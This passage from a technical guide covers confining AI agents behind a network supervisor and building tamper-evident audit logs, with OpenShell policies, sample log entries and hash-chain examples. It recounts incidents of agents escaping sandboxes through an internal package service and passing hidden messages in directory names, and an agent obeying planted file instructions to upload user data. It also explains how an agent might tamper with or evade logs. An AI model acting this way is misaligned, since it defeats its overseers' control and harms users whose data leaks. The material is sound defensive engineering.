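The 7% slowdown comes from adding a second confidential virtual machine to a baseline that already ran in one, so an operator moving from ordinary containers might see a larger slowdown. The baseline could use all three processor cores, while the agent had only two under Airlock, which may account for part of the difference. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock because the agent happened to take fewer steps, so differences of a few percent may be chance. The team did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

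### Choosing a placement

A reasonable rule is to choose the least separation between the supervisor and the agent that prevents the agent from using its existing permissions to change the policy or the log. If the failure of one part could still cause unacceptable harm, the designer should add another boundary.

Where to place the supervisor depends first on the agent's privileges. A library may be enough for an agent that can only call a few read-only tools and cannot run code. An agent that runs commands needs at least a supervisor running under a different account. If the agent also needs administrator rights, for example to install system packages or build containers, it should run in a virtual machine so that it has its own kernel.

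The second step depends on what the agent can reach. A separate account or container would probably be enough for the package update in a public project, if the sandbox holds no credentials. The same update in a repository that deploys to a bank's live systems justifies a virtual machine, with the policy and the log under an account that the developer does not use.

One boundary is not enough for agents with strong hacking skills. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI redesigned its research networks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so that compromising a single workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI applies its strictest controls to its most capable models and to all work involving cyberattacks. A smaller operator can get some of the same benefit by running the proxy on the host and,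 on another machine, a firewall that accepts only the proxy's traffic. A confidential virtual machine makes the most sense when the operator cannot trust the host at all, perhaps because another company runs it.

Human approval can also fail. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and it recommends stronger isolation for users who cannot judge what a command will do. If a tired user can add a host to the allowlist with a careless click, protecting the policy depends partly on that user.

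The policy and the log can be in different places. The policy must be wherever the supervisor makes its decisions, but the supervisor can send log entries to another machine as it writes them. This improves every placement in which the agent cannot control the supervisor, and it is usually much easier than moving the supervisor.

### The supervisor as a target

A supervisor that interprets web traffic, holds credentials and serves files is a substantial program, and the agent controls much of its input. It may therefore give the agent more to attack, and there is good evidence for this concern. Ghosh's system has about 25,600 lines of code, not counting tests. He used automated tests to feed malformed input to the parts that read untrusted data and found nine faults, all since fixed. Abdollahi and colleagues add about 12,600 lines to existing software, and their trusted machine also contains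 the Linux kernel.

Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. Its hypervisors and gVisor have been dependable, but its own allowlist proxy failed. The proxy for Claude Cowork checked only where traffic was going, and it allowed all traffic to Anthropic's API because the product needs that API. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account.

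This is a reason to design the supervisor carefully, but not to do without one. An agent that shares an account with its log can change the log without exploiting a flaw, whereas an agent behind even a mediocre supervisor has to find a flaw first. The number of lines of code matters less than how many of them the agent's input can reach and what a flaw in those lines would expose. Ghosh's nine faults were in code that reads hostile data, and that code does not need permission to rewrite the log.

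The builder can split the supervisor into two programs. The one that reads requests should run under its own account, which can add log entries but not change old ones. The other, much smaller, should store the entries and accept nothing else from the request reader. An agent that took over the request reader could then send false entries and let forbidden requests through, but it could not erase the record of how it got in. Each agent should also have its own request reader, holding only that agent's credentials, so that an agent that takes over its reader does not get the other agents' credentials.

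## How to send all network traffic through the proxy

The supervisor's log is complete only if the proxy is the sandbox's only route to the network. The operating system or the virtual machine has to enforce this, because a program inside the sandbox cannot ignore their restrictions. Setting an environment variable such as HTTPS_PROXY, a common first attempt, gives programs the proxy's address but doesn't force them to use it. Most download tools do use it, but a script can open its own connection without reading the variable, and an agent can clear the variable with one command.

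### Closing every other exit

The work goes in this order:

1. Take away the sandbox's network connection, so that it can reach nothing at all.
2. Add one channel, which leads only to the supervisor.
3. Have the supervisor refuse every request that no rule permits.
4. Send name lookups through the same channel, and check the addresses that come back.
5. Start the agent only after the supervisor has confirmed that the boundary is in place, and stop the agent if the supervisor disappears.

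OpenShell carries out the first two steps with whatever tools the platform offers, as NVIDIA's current architecture page explains.

| Platform | What removes the direct route | The one channel left |
|---|---|---|
| Docker or Podman | The agent's container has networking turned off | A Unix socket, which connects programs on the same machine |
| Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines | A NetworkPolicy rule allows traffic only to the supervisor | A private network service |
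| Virtual machine | The machine has no network device | vsock, a direct link between the virtual machine and its host |

Giving a sandbox no network device is less error-prone than blocking its traffic with a rule. Kubernetes accepts a NetworkPolicy even if the installed network plugin does not enforce it, which leaves the sandbox with an open route that the configuration appears to forbid. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* therefore tells operators to verify that the plugin enforces the rule and to restrict who can edit the rule or the labels it depends on.

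Some sandboxes allow most traffic by default. In March 2026, Docker documented a default policy for new sandboxes that permitted all traffic except to blocked address ranges, such as private networks. Under that policy, the setup script's request to downloads.example.net would have succeeded. Defaults change between versions, so a builder should check the policy in force.

Before a program connects to pypi.org, it looks up the site's numeric address in the domain name system (DNS). The lookup may reach a server run by the domain's owner, so a name that contains a secret can leak it even if the proxy blocks the connection itself. The supervisor should therefore do the lookups, and only for names that a rule permits. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* warns that, for connections the proxy does not inspect, a wildcard entry permits lookups for every matching name and can let data out that way.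 Rules that list exact host names avoid this problem.

The proxy should also check the address that a permitted name resolves to, because the name's owner can point it at an address inside the operator's network. One dangerous target is the cloud provider's metadata service at 169.254.169.254, which can give credentials to machines that request them. OpenShell looks up the name after the policy has allowed it and refuses private addresses, unless the operator has named that internal host exactly or listed its address. It always refuses the metadata address and addresses that mean "this machine". The proxy should connect to the address it checked, since a second lookup might return a different one.

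OpenShell also covers the last step. The agent cannot start until the supervisor has confirmed the boundary. If the link to the supervisor drops, the sandbox freezes the agent. Only the same supervisor process can resume it, even if a replacement has valid credentials, so the operator can lose a long run if the supervisor crashes.

### One connection through OpenShell

In the package update, the installer has to reach pypi.org. The sandbox contains the agent and a small program without special privileges, which Abdollahi and colleagues call the broker. The connection then goes through these stages:

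1. The installer looks up pypi.org and asks the kernel for a connection to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. A kernel filter holds each call and notifies the broker.
2. The broker finds out from the kernel's process records which program made the call. It does not rely on a name that the program supplies.
3. The broker passes the request to the supervisor over a single encrypted connection, on which each side has proved its identity. Every request has its own stream there, so a slow download cannot hold up the others.
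4. The supervisor compares the host, the port and the calling program with the policy. All three must match the same entry.
5. If they match, the supervisor checks the address, opens the real connection itself and relays the data. If they don't, it refuses.

The sandbox holds only a stream to the supervisor, never a connection to the internet. When the setup script's curl command requests downloads.example.net, the request stops at the fourth stage, and the supervisor logs the refusal.

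The program's name is less reliable than the host and port. The supervisor opens the connection, so the host and port are certain, but the program's name comes from the broker, which is on the agent's side of the boundary. An agent that took over the broker could name a program that the policy favours, but it could still reach only hosts on the allowlist. The program rule is a useful restriction while the sandbox is intact, but the host rule has to hold even after the agent has broken the sandbox.

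NVIDIA's OpenShell takes a fingerprint of each permitted program when it first runs and refuses connections if the file later changes, so an agent cannot simply replace the installer with another program of the same name. But an entry in the program rule also covers any program started by the one it lists. If an entry lists the shell or the agent's own program, nearly every command the agent runs will qualify.

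Descriptions of OpenShell differ on where the proxy runs. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces default-deny networking* (2026), last updated in March, places enforcement inside the sandbox. In a May version of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the supervisor runs inside every sandbox and starts the agent as a child process. In a June version of NVIDIA's best practices, the proxy listens at the far end of a virtual network cable, the only place the sandbox's traffic can go. The current architecture page puts the supervisor outside the sandbox, in its own container or Kubernetes pod, or in a process on the host. Abdollahi and colleagues, who worked with version 0.1.2, also describe two separate environments.

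Most likely, NVIDIA moved the supervisor during 2026 and older pages are still in circulation. The difference matters because, in the earlier design, an agent that broke its process limits would have been in the same environment as the program that checked it. An operator can check which design an installation uses by listing the running containers or host processes and looking for a supervisor separate from the agent.

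### Host names or whole requests

Web traffic is normally encrypted with TLS, a protocol in which the server proves its identity with a certificate. A proxy can filter this traffic by host name without decrypting it, or it can decrypt the traffic and read each request.

| | Filtering by host name | Decrypting |
|---|---|---|
| What the proxy can check | Host, port and calling program | Also the method (such as GET to read or POST to send), the path, and sometimes the operation named in the body |
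| What it can record | Each connection, its time and its size | Each request within the connection |
| What it cannot distinguish | Downloading a file from uploading one | A harmless request from a harmful one with the same method and path |
| What it breaks | Very little | Programs that reject the proxy's certificate or must present one of their own |
| What an attacker gains by taking over the proxy | A list of the sites in use | The contents of the traffic, including passwords |

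To decrypt traffic, the proxy maintains one encrypted connection with the program and another with the real server. It has to present the program with a certificate for the site, so OpenShell creates a temporary certificate authority for each sandbox and sets environment variables that make common tools trust it. If a program ignores those variables, it rejects the certificate and its connection fails.

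Decrypting traffic at the proxy can break legitimate connections. In *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, a forum thread, a user describes a documentation search that stopped with a certificate error while the agent's ordinary web search worked. The documentation search ran in a container that did not trust the proxy's certificate, and the user asked how to make the container trust it. Connections can also fail when a server requires a certificate from the client, because the proxy doesn't have that certificate. OpenShell has a setting that turns off decryption for such a site, but the proxy then can't apply its request rules there.

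Even after decryption, a request's method and path also don't always show what it does. In GraphQL, a query language for web services, reading a record and deleting one can use the same method and path, so the proxy must parse the body to distinguish them, as OpenShell does. OpenShell can also restrict which tools an agent calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, but it does not yet check the arguments, so the agent can pass any input to a permitted tool. A read-only rule limits what the agent can change at a site but doesn't stop it from sending secrets there, because a GET request can carry data in its path or query.

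The case for decrypting traffic is strong wherever the agent holds a credential or could write something other people will read, but I would not decrypt everything on principle. For a public download server that accepts no uploads, host-name filtering may be enough. NVIDIA's OpenShell similarly rejects uninspected traffic to a site for which it holds a credential, unless the operator makes an explicit exception.

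### A policy for the package update

The update only has to read from two hosts. This policy uses OpenShell's format:

```yaml
version: 1
network_policies:
  pypi_read:
    name: pypi-read
    endpoints:
      - host: pypi.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/simple/**"
      - host: files.pythonhosted.org
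        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/packages/**"
          - allow:
              method: HEAD
              path: "/packages/**"
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/uv
```

The line "protocol: rest" turns on the rules for methods and paths. "enforcement: enforce" is also necessary, because under the default setting, "audit", the proxy logs a request that breaks those rules and then forwards it. Even NVIDIA's policy reference omits this line from a full example meant to give an agent read-only access to the JavaScript package registry. If the documented default applies, the proxy would log an attempt to write to the registry and let it through. NVIDIA recommends running in audit mode first, to find rules that would break legitimate work, and then switching to "enforce".

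The original example used pip, but this policy names uv, another Python package installer. pip is usually a Python script, so the kernel reports the Python interpreter as the running program. OpenShell no longer accepts a path from the command line as proof of identity, so an entry for pip may never match, and an entry for the interpreter would admit every Python script in the sandbox. uv is a compiled program, so the kernel reports uv's own path.

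| Request | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| uv reads a package's page on pypi.org | Allowed | Host, port, program, method and path all match |
| uv sends a POST request to pypi.org | Refused | No rule permits POST |
| curl reads the same page on pypi.org | Refused | curl is not a listed program |
| A build script started by uv reads from pypi.org | Allowed | uv is its ancestor |
| curl reads from downloads.example.net | Refused | No entry names the host |

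The build script is the weakest point because a Python package can run its own code during installation, with uv's permissions. That code can read more packages, but it cannot upload anything to either host. If the agent's harness also runs inside the sandbox, it needs a separate entry for the model provider's API, with its own program listed. That entry deserves more care than this one because it has to allow uploads.

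When OpenShell refuses a request to a host that is not in the policy, it shows the request to the operator, who can approve it. The approval lasts for the rest of the sandbox's life, even across restarts, so allowing the optional component once also allows every later request that matches the new entry. OpenShell can also accept rule changes that the agent proposes. A program checks each proposal for risky new access, such as a new host reachable with credentials, and holds any it flags for a person to review. An operator who wants a fixed allowlist should change the policy only between runs.

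### Keeping the real keys outside

Public packages can be downloaded without a key, but private registries and almost all services where the agent does useful work require one. An agent that has a key can send it to any host on the allowlist. With credential injection, the agent never receives the key. NVIDIA's *Providers* explains how this works in OpenShell. The agent's environment contains a meaningless placeholder instead of the key. The agent's tools put the placeholder in their requests, and the proxy replaces it with the real key just before forwarding them.

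The proxy first makes two checks. The network policy must allow the program to contact the destination, and the key must be bound to that host, port and path. For example, OpenShell's standard profile binds a GitHub token to github.com and api.github.com. Suppose the policy also allows uploads.example.com, and a planted instruction leads the agent to try to send the token there. The request passes the network check but fails the binding check, so the proxy refuses it and logs a security finding that omits the placeholder and the key. Docker's proxy likewise checks the destination before it fetches a key.

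Injection also helps if the other defences fail. An agent that finds an unguarded route to the internet still lacks the operator's keys. Abdollahi and colleagues list this among the guarantees that should survive such a failure.

An agent that cannot read a key can still use it to do whatever the policy and the key together permit, so the key should carry few rights and expire soon. OpenShell's gateway, the service that manages its sandboxes, can issue temporary keys from a long-lived secret that only the gateway holds. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that the real key could still reach the sandbox if a site repeats a request's headers in its response. They suggest credentials that are useless to anyone who copies them, such as those based on a private key that never leaves the proxy.

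A proxy that only replaces placeholders does not stop an agent from using somebody else's key. Claude Cowork had this gap, and the planted instructions supplied an attacker's key for an API that the proxy allowed. In OpenShell's stricter mode for Amazon's cloud services, the proxy discards any authorisation in the agent's request and signs the request with the operator's key. A proxy for another API should do the same, so that the data goes to the operator's account whatever key the agent was given.

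### What the allowed services can reach

An allowlist names the hosts that the agent can contact directly. If one of those hosts fetches pages, runs code or forwards messages on request, the agent may also be able to reach whatever that host can reach. If the host stores what the agent writes, the agent can reach everyone who reads that text.

OpenAI's agents used both routes in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of the sandboxes had no internet access but could use an internal service that supplied software packages. That service had its own internet connection for downloading packages, and the agents found ways to make it send other requests for them. Agents that were supposed to work alone also exchanged messages through files they wrote to the service. A log at the sandbox boundary would have shown connections to one approved internal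 host, though some of the requests might have looked odd for a package service.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents got past its restrictions by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. Testing will always miss some flaws like these, so the setup has to limit what an agent can gain by exploiting one. For a package service, that requires four changes.

The proxy should allow only the methods and paths that package installation needs. This blocks uploads and administrative functions, which removes most ways of leaving messages. A read request can still cause an outside connection, because many package services fetch a missing package from the internet when someone requests it.

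The operator should restrict the service's own outbound connections with a firewall that the service cannot change. A service that mirrors Python packages needs to reach pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org. If the operator fills it with approved packages in advance, it needs no internet access. I think restricting these connections is the most valuable of the four measures, and OpenAI's experience supports this. After the company rebuilt the service and tightened access to it, agents regained internet access through another of its functions, because the repairs had left its outside connection in place.

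Each run should have its own read-only credential for the service. If a run must write, its credential should give access to a private area that other runs cannot read. OpenAI's agents needed very little to communicate, and after the rebuild they encoded messages in directory names. Separate credentials also let the operator see in the service's log which run made a request, and cut off one run without stopping the rest. OpenShell applies this principle to its own parts. The tokens its supervisor uses belong to one run of one sandbox and stop working when the sandbox restarts.

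The last change is to add a second network control that does not depend on the first. Docker's sandboxes can forward traffic to another proxy after applying their own policy, according to Docker's *Configure an upstream proxy*. Airlock likewise places a gate beyond OpenShell's supervisor. The gate holds each new encrypted web connection until a record of it has reached the outside ledger. To limit where traffic goes, the second control needs its own allowlist and a different administrator account. It should preferably use different software too, because two copies of one proxy will share its flaws.

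Controls on outgoing traffic also have to cover the package service. Traffic that the service sends on an agent's behalf does not pass back through the sandbox's proxy, so a control that monitors only the proxy's outgoing traffic will miss it. A firewall at the edge of the whole network, with separate rules for the proxy and the package service, would catch a request from the service to any host other than the two registries.

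## What to record about each attempt

Someone investigating a run may open the audit trail months later, when the sandbox no longer exists and the policy has changed. Each entry should therefore show what the agent requested, which rule allowed or blocked it, and what data left the machine.

| Field | Contents | Use to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Run, agent and user | Identifiers that the supervisor assigned when the run began | Separates runs and identifies the person the agent worked for |
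| Sequence number | A count that rises by one with each entry in the run | Puts entries in order and exposes a gap |
| Time | The supervisor's clock, in UTC, to the millisecond | Matches the entry with the transcript and other logs |
| Calling program | Path and fingerprint of the program file | Distinguishes the installer from a script |
| Destination | Host name, port and the numeric address used | Identifies where the data went |
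| Method and path | Taken from the request, if the proxy decrypts it | Distinguishes reading from writing |
| Decision and reason | Allow or deny, with the rule or a reason code | Explains the decision |
| Policy hash | A fingerprint of the exact rules in force | Lets the reader repeat the decision |
| Authorising person | Whoever approved an exception, if anyone did | Identifies who to ask |
| Outcome | The server's response code, or an error | Indicates whether the request succeeded |
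| Bytes moved | A count for each direction | Reveals an upload where the task needed only a download |

The supervisor should fill in these fields from its own observations. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) describes a system that identifies an agent by the credential it connects with and overrides any conflicting name in the request. The supervisor can do the same because each sandbox has its own channel to it. OpenShell gets the calling program's name from the less trusted broker, so the entry should list the broker as the source of that name.

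The policy hash belongs in every entry because the policy can change during a run, for example when an operator approves a new host. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a trace may list an agent's tool calls without the version of the policy that allowed them.

Refusals are easier to count if each is recorded with a fixed code instead of free text. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record format with nine such codes. The closest code for an unlisted host means only that the agent lacks a permission, so it would not distinguish an unlisted host from a forbidden method. A proxy therefore needs its own codes, which the format permits.

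### Two entries from the package update

The entries below use the policy for uv. All values are invented, and the hashes are shortened. The record of the allowed download has two parts, an attempt and an outcome.

```json
{"type": "attempt", "seq": 8, "time": "2026-09-15T14:02:12.418Z",
 "run": "run-4821", "agent": "package-updater", "user": "dev-17",
 "program": {"path": "/usr/local/bin/uv", "sha256": "5c1e...",
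             "source": "broker"},
 "requested": {"host": "files.pythonhosted.org", "port": 443,
               "method": "GET",
               "path": "/packages/.../examplelib-2.4.0-py3-none-any.whl",
               "credential": null},
 "decision": "allow", "reason": "RULE_MATCH:pypi-read",
 "policy_sha256": "91d0...", "approved_by": null}

{"type": "outcome", "seq": 9, "attempt": 8, "run": "run-4821",
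 "time": "2026-09-15T14:02:12.871Z",
 "sent": {"host": "files.pythonhosted.org", "address": "203.0.113.20",
          "port": 443, "method": "GET",
          "path": "/packages/.../examplelib-2.4.0-py3-none-any.whl",
          "credential": null},
 "result": "completed", "status": 200,
 "bytes_out": 412, "bytes_in": 186204, "body_in_sha256": "e07b..."}
```

The hash of the downloaded file is optional, but with it the operator can find every run that received that exact file if the registry later withdraws the release.

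The blocked request needs only one part, because nothing happened after the refusal:

```json
{"type": "attempt", "seq": 14, "time": "2026-09-15T14:02:41.237Z",
 "run": "run-4821", "agent": "package-updater", "user": "dev-17",
 "program": {"path": "/usr/bin/curl", "sha256": "a83f...",
             "source": "broker"},
 "requested": {"host": "downloads.example.net", "port": 443,
               "method": null, "path": null, "credential": null},
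 "decision": "deny", "reason": "HOST_NOT_LISTED",
 "policy_sha256": "91d0...", "approved_by": null,
 "result": "not_connected", "bytes_out": 0, "bytes_in": 0}
```

The numbers between 9 and 14 belong to entries not shown here, such as name lookups. The method and path are empty because the proxy refused the connection before curl could send its request. The proxy could instead accept the connection with its temporary certificate, read the request and refuse it. The entry would then include the file that the setup script was trying to download, but the proxy would have to parse more hostile input. For most unlisted hosts, the hostname is probably enough.

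The agent controls some of this text, including the host name and the path. In a plain-text log, a path that contains a line break could look like an extra entry. A JSON library prevents this by escaping the line break. Sharif requires software that checks the records to reject any larger than 256 kilobytes, so an agent might try to get its own entry rejected by including a very long value. The supervisor should shorten such a value and store the length and hash of the original, or refuse the request.

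### Writing the attempt before acting

If the supervisor writes an entry only after a request has finished, a crash at the wrong moment leaves an action with no record. This matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a file or sending a message. The supervisor should handle these in a fixed order:

1. Check the request against the policy.
2. Write the attempt, and wait until the storage confirms it.
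3. Open the connection and send the request.
4. Write the outcome as a new record that refers to the attempt.

If the storage does not confirm the write in step 2, the supervisor should refuse the request. If the supervisor crashes after step 2, the log contains an attempt without an outcome. The request may have gone out, and an investigator can check this with the remote service. After a restart, the supervisor should record the outcome as unknown and not automatically resend the request, since that could publish the file twice.

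Sharif requires this order for any action by a high-risk system that changes something outside it. He argues that a record written afterwards can describe what happened but cannot prove that a check came first. His format has a field stating whether the writer made the record before or after the action. This is only the writer's claim, which is credible if the writer also controls the connection, as a proxy does, but is very weak evidence if the agent fills it in.

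Strictly, the rule covers every outgoing request, since even a download can leak data. A workable compromise is to hold each request until its entry is on the supervisor's own disk, and to wait for a copy on another machine only if the request uses a credential or can change something. The delay is usually tolerable. If each disk write takes 5 milliseconds, a run with 200 sequential requests takes one second longer. Airlock follows a stricter version of this rule by waiting for its outside ledger.

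### What the agent asked for and what left the machine

A proxy changes many of the requests it forwards, for example by inserting a real key or adding a signature. The record of the attempt should describe the request as the agent made it, and the record of the outcome should describe the request as the proxy sent it. A reader needs the proxy's version to detect a fault in the proxy, and the agent's version to tell whether the agent or the proxy caused a problem.

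The credential field should contain an identifier for the key, never the key itself. In the Claude Cowork upload, an entry marking the attacker's key as unknown to the operator would have stood out from ordinary traffic.

Munoz compares the two versions by their hashes. A record written before dispatch contains a hash of the authorised request, and a closing record contains a hash of the request that went out. Matching hashes show that the content stayed the same, apart from volatile fields stripped before hashing. But the hashes cover only the request body, so the same body sent to a different path would also match. Munoz suggests adding a signature over the method, path and headers, although his reference implementation does not yet produce one. A proxy log can avoid the problem by listing the host, method and path in both records, as the sample does.

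The program in the sandbox usually follows a redirect by making a new request, which gets its own log entry. If the proxy follows redirects itself, it has to check and log each new destination.

### Keeping the volume manageable

Network entries are small enough to keep in full. The entry for the allowed download above takes up roughly a kilobyte. If 20,000 runs make 200 connections each, their entries take up about 4 gigabytes before compression.

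File reads are far more numerous, because a test suite or package installation can open tens of thousands of files. If the supervisor also serves files, as Airlock's does, and each of those runs reads 30,000 files, even 200 bytes per read adds up to 120 gigabytes, mostly repeated entries for the same library files. The supervisor can summarise these reads by program and folder, with a count, a total size, and the first and last times. It should still write a separate entry for every file change, every refused read, and every read of a file that holds keys or personal data.

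A summary doesn't show the order of events, which matters if the agent read a customer list shortly before an upload. The supervisor should therefore close the current summary whenever the agent makes a request that could send out a lot of data, so that a reader can see which folders the agent had read by then.

Every refusal should get its own entry, even if a script repeats the same request thousands of times. Dropping entries would let an agent hide one unusual request among many ordinary ones. To keep a script from filling the disk, the supervisor should slow its replies to the script after a number of refusals.

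### Removing secrets and personal data

The supervisor should remove secrets before it writes an entry, because nobody can delete them from append-only storage later. It can log the agent's placeholder instead of the real key, and list the names of headers without their values. Secrets in paths and query values are harder to remove, because some web services put an access token in the address and an agent may have put a secret there itself.

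The operator can replace each sensitive value in the log with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that only the holder of a secret key can compute. An ordinary hash protects the values less well, because anyone who can read the log could hash every possible phone number and look for a match. If a customer's token later turns up in public, the operator can compute its keyed hash and search the log for it, but the search will miss a token that the agent encoded or split into pieces.

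Sharif suggests taking an ordinary hash of an action's full content before redacting it, so that an operator can later prove that the content existed. This works well for a long document but poorly for short, predictable content, which someone could recover by hashing guesses until one matches.

Request bodies may contain whole files, but the log needs only each body's size and hash. Where the policy permits uploads, the operator may want full copies to find out exactly what leaked, and should keep them in a separate encrypted store. Sharif handles deletion with a tombstone, a record that replaces the deleted one in the log. A separate store is simpler because the operator can delete a file there without touching the log. The copy of the transcript needs the same protection because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, sensitive data may appear in an agent's intermediate messages even when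 nobody meant to show it to the user.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, warn that services sharing an identifier can use it to track an agent, and through it a user, across services. The supervisor should therefore keep its run identifier out of the requests it forwards, or give each service a different one. In the log, a pseudonym such as "dev-17" is enough if the operator stores the list of real names elsewhere.

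### Retention and access

The operator must keep the log for longer than problems usually take to come to light. A registry may discover a malicious release weeks after an agent installed it, and a stolen key may go unused for months. If the 20,000 runs above are one month's work, a year of network entries needs less than 50 gigabytes, so storage is no reason to delete them early. Full request bodies and transcripts are larger and more sensitive, and keeping them for a few months may be enough. The operator must also keep each version of the policy for as long as any entry contains its hash, because nobody can recover the rules from the hash.

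According to Shi and DiFranzo, developers need detailed sequences of actions and errors, auditors need policy versions and permissions, and an outsider affected by an action may need only the part of the log that concerns them. The operator can produce a separate view for each reader from the same entries, linked by their identifiers. The agent should have no access to the log, because it would expose other users' data and reveal what the supervisor can observe. The supervisor should also record who reads the log.

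### What the standards and the law require

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working draft on agent identity called AIMS. It replaced *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) in September, after a working group had adopted the earlier text. Section 11 of the July version (IETF, 2026) lists the minimum that a log must record.

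| AIMS minimum | In the sample entries |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | Agent and run |
| User or system the agent acts for | User |
| Resource or tool | Host and port |
| Action requested and decision | Method, path and decision |
| Time and an identifier for the request | Time, run and sequence number |
| Risk assessment that influenced the decision | None, because a fixed allowlist does not use one |
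| Revocations and other remedies, with their cause | None |

The last row shows a gap in the sample. When an operator revokes a key or stops a run, the supervisor should add an entry that gives the reason. The sample also records the calling program, policy version, outcome and bytes moved, which are not among AIMS's minimum fields. AIMS requires records to be tamper-evident but lets each deployment decide how long to keep them. It is a draft and creates no legal duty.

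*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the AIMS minimum also omits the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, asks operators to log these details in its 2026 list of risks for agentic applications. For web requests, operators can do this by logging the path and the hash of the body.

The EU AI Act is binding, but Article 12 applies only to high-risk systems, which must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. After the 2026 amendment, this duty begins on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Older guidance and Sharif's draft of August 2026 still give the earlier date of 2 August 2026. An agent that updates packages would not normally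 count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants probably would. The operator of a high-risk system should check the Act's rules on keeping logs before setting a deletion date. Two standards on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were still awaiting final approval in September.

None of these three texts appears to require a record that the agent cannot write. AIMS specifies what the log must contain and requires that alterations be detectable, but it does not specify who writes the log. Article 12 requires automatic recording, which a harness running under the agent's own account could provide. *Auditable Claims* proposes that future guidance require a second writer for every important class of action, so its survey of the three texts evidently found no such rule.

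Kühlewind and Birkholz, as individual contributors to the IETF, propose that services record requests "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent", and that the audit store be separate from the agent. Their September revision, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), also allows the party that runs the agent to run the store, though they acknowledge that this requires more trust in that party. A common rule may take a while, since the IETF declined a request in July for a session on the subject, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability* (Kühlewind, 2026).

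Until then, operators have to write the requirement into their own specifications and contracts. Sharif's format has a field for the component that wrote each record. If that field is missing, a reader must assume that the agent wrote the record, so a supervisor that exports its log in this format should always fill it in.

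## How to make altered or missing entries detectable

Even if the agent cannot reach the log, a storage administrator or an attacker who has taken over the supervisor could change an entry. A log is tamper-evident if a later check can reveal such changes, though the check cannot undo them. The methods for this are decades old and add little overhead. Each misses some attacks, so builders usually combine several.

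### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same result. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || record i)

Here H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of data. In a toy version that can be worked by hand, a number stands for each record, and H multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the record's number and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0. The table applies this to three entries from the package update and then changes one of them.

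| Entry | Record | Hash | Record after the edit | Correct hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uv reads the package's page | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| uv downloads version 2.4.0 | 240 | 340 | 230 | 330 |
| The proxy refuses curl | 403 | 943 | 403 | 633 |

The hash of the download entry comes from 31 × 100 + 240 = 3,340, which leaves 340. Suppose version 2.4.0 turns out to be malicious, and someone hides the download by changing the record to version 2.3.0. If they leave the hashes alone, anyone who recalculates the chain gets 330 where the log has 340. If they correct only that hash, the hash of the curl entry no longer matches its recalculated value.

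But they can also recalculate every hash from the edit to the end, which takes a computer very little time. The calculation uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can do it. The new chain of 100, 330 and 633 is valid, and only someone who noted the number 943 beforehand can tell it isn't the original. Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because the remaining hashes don't change.

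Brian Kuan's *halo-record*, an open-source Python package that records an agent's actions, uses this kind of chain. Its documentation warns that an operator can delete the records of a bad day and rebuild the rest of the chain. Sharif's draft format also uses a chain but makes signatures optional, so a log can follow the format and still have this weakness.

When building a chain, the supervisor has to convert each entry to one standard form before hashing it, because the same JSON entry can list its fields in a different order. Otherwise, a check may fail on a log that nobody has altered. Chaining the hash of each entry instead of the entry itself lets the operator delete an old entry that contains personal data, keep its hash and still verify the rest. Each entry should include a random value, so that nobody can recover a deleted one by hashing guesses at its contents.

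### Keys that the supervisor destroys

To prevent outsiders from rebuilding the chain, the supervisor can use a secret key to add a keyed hash, called a message authentication code (MAC), to each entry. But whether it uses a MAC or an ordinary digital signature, the supervisor needs the key for every new entry, so an attacker who takes over the supervisor gets the key and can rewrite the whole log.

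Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved this in 1998 by replacing the key after every entry:

1. Before the log opens, the supervisor and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a first key, A(0).
2. For each entry, the supervisor extends the hash chain and computes a MAC of the newest hash with the current key.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one, A(j+1) = H("Increment Hash", A(j)), and erases A(j).
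4. To check the log, the trusted machine starts from A(0), derives every later key and recomputes the MACs.

An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but cannot run the hash function backwards to work out the earlier keys, so any change to the first 500 entries will show. The attacker also cannot read those entries, because the method encrypts each one with a key derived from the same sequence. The protection depends on erasing the old keys. If the attacker arrives after the supervisor writes an entry but before it replaces the key, they can alter that entry. A copy of A(0) in a backup would expose the entire log.

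Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge three limits to the method. Nothing protects entries written after the takeover. The method can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one. Prevention would require a write-once disk or a paper printout, and they mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Finally, nobody discovers a deletion until the logging machine next contacts the trusted one.

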